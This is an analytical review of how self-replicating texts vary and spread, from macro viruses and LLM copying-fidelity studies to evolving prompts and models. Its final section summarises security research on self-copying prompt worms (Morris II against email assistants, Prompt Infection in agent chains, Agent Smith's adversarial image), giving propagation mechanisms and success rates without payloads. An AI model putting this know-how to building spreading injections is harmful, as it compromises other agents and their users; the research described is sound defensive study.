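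Other viruses acquired new macros as they spread. Cebu's author had written it to copy every macro in a document, apparently without considering that users might have their own macros. One user who suspected an infection installed Microsoft's antivirus tool, which consisted of macros, and the virus then spread copies of the tool from document to document. A virus called CAP acquired macros from so many places that Bontchev had to revise the definition of a macro virus to avoid counting every combination as a new virus. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, reports that some viruses exchanged macros when they infected the same computer and kept spreading in their new form. The paper also reports reduced viruses that could no longer spread.

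Antivirus programs sometimes created new virus variants. Bontchev found that when a computer was infected with both a known virus and an unfamiliar one called Dzt, many scanners mistook the mixture for the known virus and removed only some of its parts. This left a working virus with one macro fewer than Dzt.

Macro viruses therefore had inherited variation that nobody had planned. The evidence for selection is much weaker. Bontchev and Muttik describe viruses that kept spreading after they changed, but this does not show that the changes helped them spread. Rapi's losses are an example of mutation bias, since the bug removed macros and never restored them.

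Chess thought selection was possible and illustrated it with an imaginary virus that displays a silly message every March. Users would notice the message and remove the virus. If a harmless macro happened to overwrite the part that displayed the message, the altered virus would escape notice and outlast the original. Chess thought that accidentally losing a part could similarly help a virus survive antivirus programs, but still expected the most important new viruses to be written on purpose.

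A large supply of variants may produce few that spread, as happened with Office 97. The new version of Word automatically translated old macros, and any viruses they contained, into a different programming language. About a thousand viruses existed in the old language, so antivirus researchers feared a wave of new ones. According to Bontchev, in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, only five of these translated viruses were reliably circulating by June 1998. Bontchev thinks the likely reasons include the slow adoption of Office 97 and the protections Microsoft had built into it.

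### Copying errors and redesign

Typists and Facebook users could change a text a good deal without stopping its spread, and their readers copied the changes. Recipients who ignored some versions and passed on others were therefore choosing among inherited variants, and new ones kept appearing without anyone directing the process. In machine-code viruses, by contrast, accidental changes were nearly always fatal, so a scanner that recognised a virus could usually keep doing so until a programmer redesigned the virus. The difference depends on how much damage the person or software reading the copy can tolerate, rather than on whether the copy is text or a program, since macro viruses were programs and still survived many errors.

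Users made changes constantly, but most of these had no visible effect on how far a text spread. Programmers made fewer changes, but often with a particular defence in mind. A self-replicating prompt could change in both ways, because it consists of ordinary language that a person can rewrite at any time. Software can now also adapt as it spreads. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype, confined to an isolated virtual environment, in which a language model adjusts the worm's behaviour, whereas earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions.

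## How faithfully language models copy text

People who retyped chain letters changed the wording, which photocopying preserved. Language model agents also have two ways to copy text. When an agent forwards an email, attaches a file or runs a copy command, ordinary software reproduces every character. The agent can also write the text out again, generating it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to its output, and repeats this until it stops. When the original passage is in the prompt, the correct next token is usually by far the most probable, but the model is not guaranteed to produce it.

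Accidental changes arise almost entirely when a model generates the copy itself, so how much a prompt varies depends on how agents copy it. Giving an agent tools does not ensure exact copies. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had four OpenAI models edit documents with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. A model can run code to change part of a file and leave the rest untouched. GPT-4.1 relied on code for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For most other edits, the models wrote out the file themselves.

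### Exact copying on request

Generated copies should be most faithful when someone asks for an exact copy. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, as well as long random strings that resembled cryptographic keys. A copy failed if it had a single wrong character, not counting stray spaces and blank lines. The table gives the percentage of exact copies.

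| Model | Random strings | Code | Scientific articles | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2 | 97.4 | 77.2 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.4 | 90.8 | 80.0 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.2 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 16.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on two of the 250 random strings but on 44% of the contracts. The contract tasks also required finding the right clauses and putting them into a structured format, and the article tasks required judging where a passage ended. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 658 examples of the contract task, its score rose from 16% to 96%, which suggests that many of its failures had little to do with copying itself. Passing on a whole message, with an obvious beginning and end, is probably closer to copying the random strings, which the best model did almost perfectly.

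Zhang and colleagues compared a model's score for the correct token with its score for the strongest competitor. The correct token usually led by a wide margin, and errors clustered at the few points where the two scores were nearly tied. At one such point, a model changed a capital letter to lowercase in the middle of a key. At another, it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure. Models also kept writing past the end of a passage. Eigen's formula gives every symbol the same chance of error, but errors in generated copies probably recur at the same points. Several hosts running the same model could therefore produce the same variant independently.

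Models also copy long texts perfectly less often than Eigen's formula predicts. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that when a model copied lists of decimal numbers into a program, its accuracy per number fell as the lists grew, so perfect copies became rare sooner than they would at a constant accuracy. At a constant 99.9%, the formula predicts perfect copies of 90% of 100-number lists and 37% of 1,000-number lists. If prose behaves the same way, using an error rate measured on short texts will overestimate the length of the longest prompt that selection could maintain.

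Even strong models find repetitive text particularly hard to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. The researchers propose that a model can copy either by keeping track of its position in the source or by searching the source for the last few tokens it wrote and adding whatever follows them. The search goes wrong when those tokens occur in many places.

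To test this, Wen and colleagues built strings by repeating a short block and then altering some of the symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition survived. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports similar failures by Qwen3.5, which returned too many characters, too few, or none when copying strings of 300 identical characters. Prose is seldom this repetitive, so these results describe a worst case.

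Models also copy text without being asked. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' written reasoning came from their prompts. With the longest prompts, about 64,000 tokens, over half of the ten-item sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning were verbatim copies. Such copying counts as a hop only if the reasoning reaches another agent.

### Damage over many edits

Agents often edit documents as well as passing them on. Laban and colleagues measured the side effects of editing in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography, by pairing each editing task with its inverse. In one pair, a model split a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files back into one in date order. A flawless model would recover the original ledger. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, making 20 edits. They scored the result with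 programs that ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, so the scores measure how much of the content survived rather than how much of the wording.

The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% for all 19. Losses were again much larger in longer documents. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents with 1,000 tokens and 60% of those with 10,000. In runs of 100 edits, its score fell below 60% and was still declining. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost completely. All four models that the researchers tested with tools did slightly worse with them than without.

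These figures overstate how much content would be lost from a message that agents simply restate, because every task required the model to reorganise the document. They may also soon be out of date. GPT-4o kept only 15% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72%.

Models often reconstructed a document almost perfectly for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of all damage. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 6.5% had such a loss by the end of the first round trip and 38% by the end of the tenth.

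The error threshold depends on how errors are clustered as well as on their average number. If a text averages one error per copy and the errors are independent, about 37% of copies are exact. If the errors come in groups of twenty with the same average, about 95% of copies are exact and the other 5% are badly damaged. The original then needs a much smaller advantage to persist, but fewer variants arise, and each is less likely to work.

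### Retelling

A model that restates a text in its own words has more freedom than one that copies or edits it. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had a model rewrite a text, then had another instance of the same model rewrite the result, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five of these chains for each combination of six models (all now superseded), 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each text had only one successor, so any consistent trend had to come from the model doing the copying.

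The researchers measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then looked for attractors, values towards which texts move wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains after 50 retellings. If s is between −1 and 1, further retelling moves texts towards an attractor at I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, suppose texts of 400 characters grow to 700 and texts of 1,200 shrink to 1,100. The difference has fallen from 800 to 400, so s is 0.5, I is 500, and the attractor is at 1,000 characters.

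Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of property, instruction and model. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Rephrased texts largely kept their original positivity. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

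A trait can be inherited even if it drifts toward an attractor. If every retelling preserves the same share of a difference, a slope of 0.5 after 50 steps means that each step preserves 98.6% of it. Even a slope of 0.01 means that each step preserves 91%. A copy could therefore closely resemble its parent while retaining almost nothing of its ancestor 50 steps back. Selection could act on such a trait if it worked faster than the differences faded. It would be much less likely to act on a trait like toxicity, which disappeared within a few steps.

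Facts can change as well as style. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. A third model broke each result into claims and checked them against the original. News articles lost accuracy roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, about 5% of the claims were still correct after ten rounds.

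In one of the news stories, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 for dropping a rock. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock. The number 50,000 survived every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Part of a text can therefore be inherited very reliably while its role changes.

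The losses depended on how the researchers set up the models. With almost no randomness in the choice of tokens, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but with more randomness it kept falling. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the losses. In separate chains where models rephrased English text, mixing different models made the text drift faster than using any one model alone. A prompt that passes between different companies' agents may therefore change more than tests with a single model suggest.

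### Texts that settle into repetition

Stenzel and colleagues, at LMU Munich, gave their models no instruction to preserve anything. In this early search for self-replicating prompts, they gave a model a text, used its reply as the next input, and continued until the replies repeated. They distinguished three levels of sameness:

- **Tokens:** the two texts contain the same tokens in the same order.
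- **Embedding:** the model represents both texts by the same list of numbers, called an embedding.
- **Meaning:** the embeddings are close together, or a person or another model judges that the texts say the same thing.

The researchers counted a text as self-replicating if at least four identical copies appeared at regular intervals, with or without other texts in between. They ran each of three models 15 times with different random seeds. Qwen 1.5, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached this point after a median of 13 steps. TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, took 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took 191 on average, and often kept the meaning while swapping synonyms such as "essential" and "vital". All three models were small even for 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how soon a current model would start to repeat itself.

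Repetition does not prove copying either. When Stenzel and colleagues started TinyDolphin with a random string of letters and numbers, it soon settled into offers of help. A model whose default reply is an offer of help will answer one offer with another, whether or not it is copying. One way to test for copying is to alter the repeating text and see whether the alteration appears in the next reply.

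The researchers also put five texts into a shared population with TinyDolphin and Qwen. At each step, one model replied to one of the texts, with another text as context, and the reply replaced the text it answered. The texts converged until they were about two character edits apart, differing mostly in whitespace. TinyDolphin put a space at the start of every text, while Qwen removed the space at the end and added a line break. These differences depended on which model had last written a text, not on which text it came from, so they were not inherited and selection could not preserve them.

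One population included both Mistral and TinyDolphin, and its starting texts were in several languages. Mistral replied in the language it received, but TinyDolphin always replied in English, and soon all the texts were in English. TinyDolphin's strong bias towards English had removed variation that Mistral would have preserved.

### Mutation without new forms

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how much variety a model produces when told to change text rather than copy it. They used short programs that steer a simulated character around a grid. They told the model to modify a program, then to modify the result, and so on in a chain of 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so there was no selection. They counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct skeletons, which record a program's structure but ignore details such as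 whether the character turns left or right.

For comparison, the researchers ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program with random code. These chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons on average, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety.

In the first experiment, Gurkan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs, making 150 chains. The model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 71% of the chains and fewer than 20 skeletons in 87%. The median chain had about ten skeletons. The wording of the instruction had a large effect, and even instructions that seemed to mean much the same could give very different results. One chain contained fewer than ten programs and another more than 250.

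The second experiment repeated four of these instructions 30 times each, to see how much of the difference was due to chance. One instruction, which asked for exploratory modifications, produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation. The other three averaged between 44 and 52 programs. One of those three, which asked for a small mutation, averaged only 1.7 skeletons per chain. Repeated runs of the same instruction gave similar results, so chance explained little of the difference.

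The third experiment used the same four instructions with seven models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs (every program in the chain was new) and 225 skeletons. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. These comparisons are tentative because each model ran only one chain per instruction.

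Many chains ended by alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when models repeatedly paraphrased text. But Gurkan and colleagues used one very small programming language and did not run the programs, so they could not tell whether the variants behaved differently. The results are better evidence of how models revisit old forms than of how much useful variation there would be in ordinary prose.

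### What a biased copier leaves for selection

Low copy fidelity does not guarantee a good supply of variants. A chain that alternates between two programs contains only two variants, even though every copy differs from its parent. Its copy fidelity is zero, and its error rate by Eigen's formula is the highest possible.

Suppose 100 agents copy a text and 90 of them change it. Selection has 90 new variants to act on if every change is different, but only three if the agents' model tends to rewrite the text in one of three ways. The same three variants are likely to appear again the next time the text is copied, even in copies descended from other variants. As a result, much of the resemblance between copies will come from the model and not from their parents.

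The pull of an attractor also limits how far selection can move a trait. Suppose that agents pass on longer versions of a text more often, so that in each generation the versions they copy are on average 10 words longer than the population as a whole. Suppose also that the model preserves a share r of any departure from its usual length and removes the rest. If the population is d words above that length, selection raises the average to d + 10, and copying reduces it to r(d + 10). The two effects balance when

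d = 10r/(1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the population settles 90 words above the model's usual length. If r is 0.5, it settles 10 words above, and if r is 0.1, only about one. Selection is equally strong in all three cases, so the differences come from the model. This calculation assumes that texts keep varying enough in length for agents to favour the longer ones. If the model also makes all copies nearly the same length, selection will have even less effect.

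An attractor can also protect a text. If the versions near it still lead agents to pass them on, the model repairs copying damage as well as causing it. The prompt would then survive partly because of the model's tendencies, and selection would have little to do with its form. If the nearby versions don't lead agents to pass them on, each retelling brings the prompt closer to losing its effect, and selection has to remove weakened copies faster than the model produces them.

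These limits are weaker where the copier preserves differences well or different models tend to change text in different ways. Even then, the added variety may not be useful. The conventional algorithm in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment found many new programs because it replaced code without regard to its meaning, but in most programming languages, such replacements usually break something. A language model's changes take the text's meaning into account, so more of its variants are likely to work, but fewer may be new.

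## Two experiments with inheritance and selection in language models

The copying chains that Perez, Gurkan and their colleagues ran did not allow selection, but two experiments from the autumn of 2026 let versions compete. In one, Hintze had very small language models copy a description of themselves. In the other, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues used a program to copy and vary the standing instructions of ordinary agents (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026).

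### A model trained on its own description

A language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it cannot reproduce by writing them out. Hintze borrowed a solution that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for self-reproducing machines. The machine carries a description of itself, follows it to build an offspring, and then copies the description into the offspring.

In Hintze's system the description, or genome, is a short computer program. A fixed environment called the box runs this program, which builds a new model and trains it on the genome. The box then prompts the trained model with a set phrase, and the model generates the genome from memory, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. This output becomes the next genome. The box draws each byte at random according to the probabilities the model has learned, so a byte is occasionally wrong. Such an error is a mutation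 because it changes the program that builds the next model.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and built a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 copies from each model. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The rest were sterile, because the genome was almost entirely working code and nearly any change broke it. One error, for example, changed the name the program used to save the trained model, so the box could not find it.

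To test whether harmless changes are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one copy, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 offspring of that mutant carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. Hintze knew the parent of every copy, so these results are stronger evidence of inheritance than the similarities between chain letters.

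### The fidelity of the first genome

Of the 60 copies, 43 were exact, so copy fidelity Q was about 0.72. By Eigen's condition, the original needs a copying advantage of more than 1/0.72, or about 1.4, to persist in competition with its mutants. Here the mutants left no copies, so the original had no competitors, and 1.4 is the number of copies a model must produce for one of them, on average, to be exact. Each model produced 20 copies, well above that number. Because the sample is small, the true fidelity could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, which would put the required number between about 1.2 and 1.7.

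The error rate per byte, u, follows from

(1 − u)^1791 = 0.72

which gives u ≈ 0.00019, or about 1.9 errors per 10,000 bytes. This is roughly twice the rate at the high end of the range for RNA viruses.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each byte, which is only approximately true. The change from "ever" to "evs." altered two neighbouring bytes, and the error in the file name altered four. Since a model generates each byte based on the ones before it, one mistake probably makes the next more likely. The figure of 1.9 is therefore closer to a count of bursts of errors than of wrong bytes. Clustering does not affect the 0.72 or the 1.4, which come directly from counting exact copies, but it matters for predictions about other genomes. At the same error rate, a genome twice as long would have a fidelity of 0.51, but only if the model memorised the longer text equally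 well.

### Selection for better copying

The first genome copied itself too accurately to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze deliberately built one that copied itself poorly. It included 48 comment lines that together determined settings such as the model's size and its learning rate, which controls how much the model adjusts its weights at each training step. An error in one of these lines changed a setting slightly but could not break the program. Only about 5.5% of this genome's copies were exact.

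Hintze then let a population of 100 such models compete. Each had the same computing budget and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce copies. The original had enough left to produce 24 copies. The box pooled all the copies and drew 100 at random to form the next generation. It did not score them, so a genome's success depended only on how many copies it produced and how many of those worked.

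Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. The population nearly died out early, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. Two mutations explain the improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two of the comment lines. The first made the model slightly larger, and the model carrying it made 12 exact copies out of 21. The second raised the learning rate, and the model carrying it made 21 exact copies out of 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

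Hintze reports only one population under these rules, so the improvement may not usually be this fast. But the cause is clear, because each mutation changed a known setting and its carrier copied itself more accurately.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose the parents that used the fewest resources to replicate, without counting how many of their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later. The score had been reasonable until a variant appeared that used few resources because it did not replicate properly. Breeding prompts with a score that only approximates how well they spread carries the same risk.

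### Adaptation and decay

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer. At each step a program tested some of the offspring and kept one of the best, so this was breeding. Each lineage carried something extra in its genome:

- **A story:** 2,141 bytes of an old short story, which the models copied but never used.
- **Facts:** 100 questions with answers, which the models could recall when asked. The program recorded the answers but did not score them.
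- **A controller:** 64 letters that steered a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The program scored only this task.

The controller handled 47.5% of the trials correctly at the start and all of them after 107 steps. A conventional algorithm that directly mutated the 64 letters improved at about the same rate. Hintze had included code in the genome to vary only the controller during training, and expects that adaptation would have been much slower without it.

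Nearly everything the program did not score decayed. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk to 1,282 bytes. Of the 100 fact lines, 26 had changed, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100. In the controller lineage, a mutation doubled the computation needed for each copy and persisted because the program did not score computation. A prompt might decay in the same way. The effect its author intended would probably erode unless it also made hosts more likely to pass the prompt on.

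These models were tiny and contained little information beyond their own genomes. Hintze also tried the method with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose offspring were trained on text the parent generated. The best-trained offspring copied the genome almost perfectly, but its margin over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Training it took about two days on a high-end processor, so breeding a population of such models is not yet practical.

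### Why accurate copiers may stop evolving

Hintze's population became more accurate at copying because accurate copiers wasted fewer offspring. Biologists expect the same of organisms, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Harmful mutations hurt a lineage immediately, while the rare beneficial ones may take many generations to appear.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this with Avida. They first held the mutation rate fixed and found that populations adapted best over about 15,000 generations at 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, but the lowest rate did best during the first 50 generations. When they let the rate evolve, it ended far below 4.6 whether it had started above or below that value. Organisms that never mutated also won all 50 contests against otherwise identical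 organisms with the best long-term rate, each in fewer than 40 generations.

Mutation rates evolved to nearly the best long-term value in a simplified world where organisms could improve without first getting worse, but fell too low when organisms had to pass through several inferior versions to reach a better one. Even in that second case, organisms that never mutated won only 2 of 250 contests, while those with the best long-term rate won 238. But every change in the environment started a new contest, and each fall in the mutation rate delayed the next beneficial mutation, which made a further fall more likely.

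Living things never reach a mutation rate of zero. One reason is that proofreading and repair take energy and time, and *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists this among the forces acting on mutation rates. Another reason is that when errors are already rare, preventing a few more brings so little benefit that chance outweighs it, especially in small populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* attributes this explanation to the biologist Michael Lynch.

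In a variant of the experiment where models passed on their weights directly, Hintze found that a computer program can avoid both limits. Each model now generated the text of a program that copied the model's weights and changed a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and selected them on the block-catching task. Their average scores rose from 50% to only 57–60%, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest rate most populations died out, but twelve escaped extinction through the same two-character change, which turned the line that made mutations into a comment. From then on, the models copied their weights perfectly. In a further 80 populations, Hintze prevented this by giving any exact copy a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

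Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself, because selection for accuracy can end in perfect copying.

### Whether this applies to prompts

Selection can make prompt copying more accurate only if hosts copy some prompts more accurately than others, copies inherit these differences, and the more accurately copied prompts leave more working copies.

The first initially seems doubtful. Hintze's genomes build the models that copy them, so a mutation can produce a better copier, but a prompt does not build the model that copies it. If a developer releases a model that copies text more accurately, every prompt benefits equally.

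But a virus that relies on its host's copying machinery can still affect its own error rate. Pereira-Gómez and Sanjuán (2015), in *Effect of mismatch repair on the mutation rate of bacteriophage ϕX174*, studied a virus that infects bacteria and uses a bacterial enzyme to copy its DNA. The bacterium has a repair system that relies on a certain four-letter sequence to correct copying errors. The virus's genome should contain this sequence about 20 times by chance, but it has none. When they inserted it in 20 places, the mutation rate fell almost eightfold and the virus grew about as fast as before under normal conditions. This shows that a text can affect how accurately it is copied even if it didn't build the copier. It isn't evidence that selection raised the virus's mutation rate, because it is unclear why the virus lacks the sequence.

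Prompts can also influence how accurately they are copied. *Copying Under Repetition* showed that models copy repetitive text less accurately. A prompt can also affect whether a host copies it or restates it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that texts asking for word-for-word copying were mostly passed on unchanged, while some others kept spreading as their content drifted. However, a prompt cannot guarantee its own accuracy as Hintze's twelve populations could, because the next host may summarise it anyway.

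The second requirement depends on how much damage errors do. If a share Λ of altered copies still work, a perfectly copied version leaves more working copies than one with fidelity Q by a factor of

1 / (Q + Λ(1 − Q))

With Hintze's Q of 0.72, perfect copying gives an advantage of 39% if no altered copies work, but only 3% if 90% of them do. Chance tends to outweigh an advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size, so 3% would hardly matter among thirty hosts.

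Evidence from Facebook posts is consistent with this. Adamic and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often people altered a text and how many copies it produced, and the text's mutation rate did not fall over time. People copied those posts, but a prompt that still gets copied after being paraphrased should likewise face little pressure towards exact copying. Hintze's argument applies better to prompts that depend on their exact wording.

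### Prompts in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues worked with prompts written in ordinary English. Each population had 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

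Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. A typical first-round agent wrote about 310 tokens and, at that rate, would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

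A program replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting knew the payment rules or received feedback, so they could not adapt deliberately.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Prompts still varied and were still inherited, but success had no influence on which ones multiplied. The researchers added this control because an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on cooperation between agents could not separate selection from bias in how models rewrote strategies.

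The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Accuracy market | Control | Token market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 67% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 310 | 309 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 383 | 160 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 2 | 1.99 |
| Original lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

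### What selection added

Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points even though nothing favoured accurate agents. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests). It could also be due to mutation bias, if Sonnet 4.6 tends to add instructions that encourage careful work when it rewrites a short prompt.

Accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market, 27 more than in the control, so selection explains only part of the rise. Selection may have added more than 27 points, because the control replaced about 48 agents per run and the accuracy market only about 19, so any bias in the rewriting had more chances to build up in the control. In the token market, selection worked against the upward trend seen in the control. Accuracy fell 27 points and ended 57 points below the control.

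Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection: the changes in accuracy in both markets and the fall in tokens in the token market. The rise in tokens in the accuracy market did not clearly differ from the control. The family trees also suggest selection in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single original agent. This never happened in the control, although the control replaced agents at the same rate.

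Wrong answers carried no penalty in the token market, but accuracy still collapsed there. Sonnet 4.6 does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, and accuracy was positively correlated with the number of tokens across all 1,751 agents (a correlation of 0.82). Prompts that discouraged writing out the steps, such as one beginning "You are a silent calculator", saved money but also produced wrong answers. Selection on one effect of a prompt can therefore change another effect that doesn't influence the prompt's success. If some wording makes hosts more likely to pass a prompt on, any side effects of that wording will spread too.

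The experiment gives good evidence of inheritance and selection, but no evidence that agents copy prompts. A program chose the parents, ordered the rewrites and installed the results, and no agent ever saw another agent's prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness, in this case profit. They also guaranteed a supply of variants by asking for them, and adjusted the wording of that request in a pilot. Gurkan and colleagues found that such wording can greatly change how much variety a model produces. By contrast, an agent that forwards a message usually has no instruction to vary it, and its own actions determine whether the message reaches another agent.

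## Published demonstrations of self-copying prompts, 2024 to 2026

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a program did all the copying, but security researchers have studied systems in which the agents themselves pass a text on. Since 2024 they have written self-replicating prompts, released them among test agents and counted how many agents became hosts. They wanted to know whether such an attack could work, so they usually recorded whether a copy succeeded but seldom how it differed from its parent.

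### Email assistants and lines of agents

Before these tests, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of prompt injection, had pointed out that a prompt in an email could act as a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. The paper illustrated this with a mock email assistant.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm that spread through a self-copying prompt. They named it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They ran it on their own laptops against an email assistant they had built for the test. The assistant saved every message in a searchable store. To answer a new email, it retrieved the most relevant older messages and gave them to GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, which wrote the reply. Each time the prompt spread, software first stored an exact copy, and a model later had to reproduce the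 text in a reply to someone else.

The researchers filled the store with real emails from one author's account and added one containing the prompt. When the assistant retrieved five or ten older messages, both models copied the prompt every time they received it, but it was retrieved for only 5–10% of incoming emails. When the assistant retrieved more messages, they included the prompt more often, but the models copied it less reliably. Gemini copied it at most 30% of the time when given 35 or more messages. At best, the prompt would have reached a new host once in every two to five emails.

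Cohen and colleagues counted a copy only if it was identical to the original. They noted that this gives a lower bound, because a partial copy may work just as well. The study therefore provides evidence about Q but not about Λ, the share of altered copies that still work. Every trial began with the original email, so the results do not show whether a copy of a copy would keep working. The harmful part of each reply could vary from hop to hop because the models' output is partly random. But the models wrote that part afresh from the same instructions, so later hosts would not inherit its wording.

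*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study, reported that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. A review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adds that this version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and that in one configuration about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. Twenty new compromises per assistant is far above the threshold for spread, but this figure does not show whether the text changes as it spreads.

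In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested longer chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, arranged as in software that processes documents in stages. The first agent read a document containing the prompt, which could reach each later agent only through the previous agent's output. For comparison, they also tested an injection that asked only the first agent to pass on an instruction. When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation, the comparison injection rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying prompt did. This is good evidence that the prompt spread because agents copied it, and not just because the first message was persuasive.

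The evidence is weaker where all agents shared the full conversation. The self-copying prompt did better there, but an agent could read it in the shared history even if the previous agent had failed to repeat it. In a task that required several agents to cooperate in stealing data, however, the version without self-copying did slightly better in longer lines of agents with a shared history. Lee and Tiwari suggest that reproducing the prompt gave each agent one more thing to get right.

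They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the prompt took an average of 4.7 turns to reach everyone in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20.

### Exact copies and rewritten copies

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reached far larger populations by spreading an image that software copied, so the model did not have to write out each copy. The image was altered so that models which saw it behaved harmfully. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text, and chatted in random pairs. The agent asking a question picked an image from its album and showed it to its partner, whose software saved it. The altered image spread from one agent to nearly all of a million simulated agents in 27 to 31 rounds.

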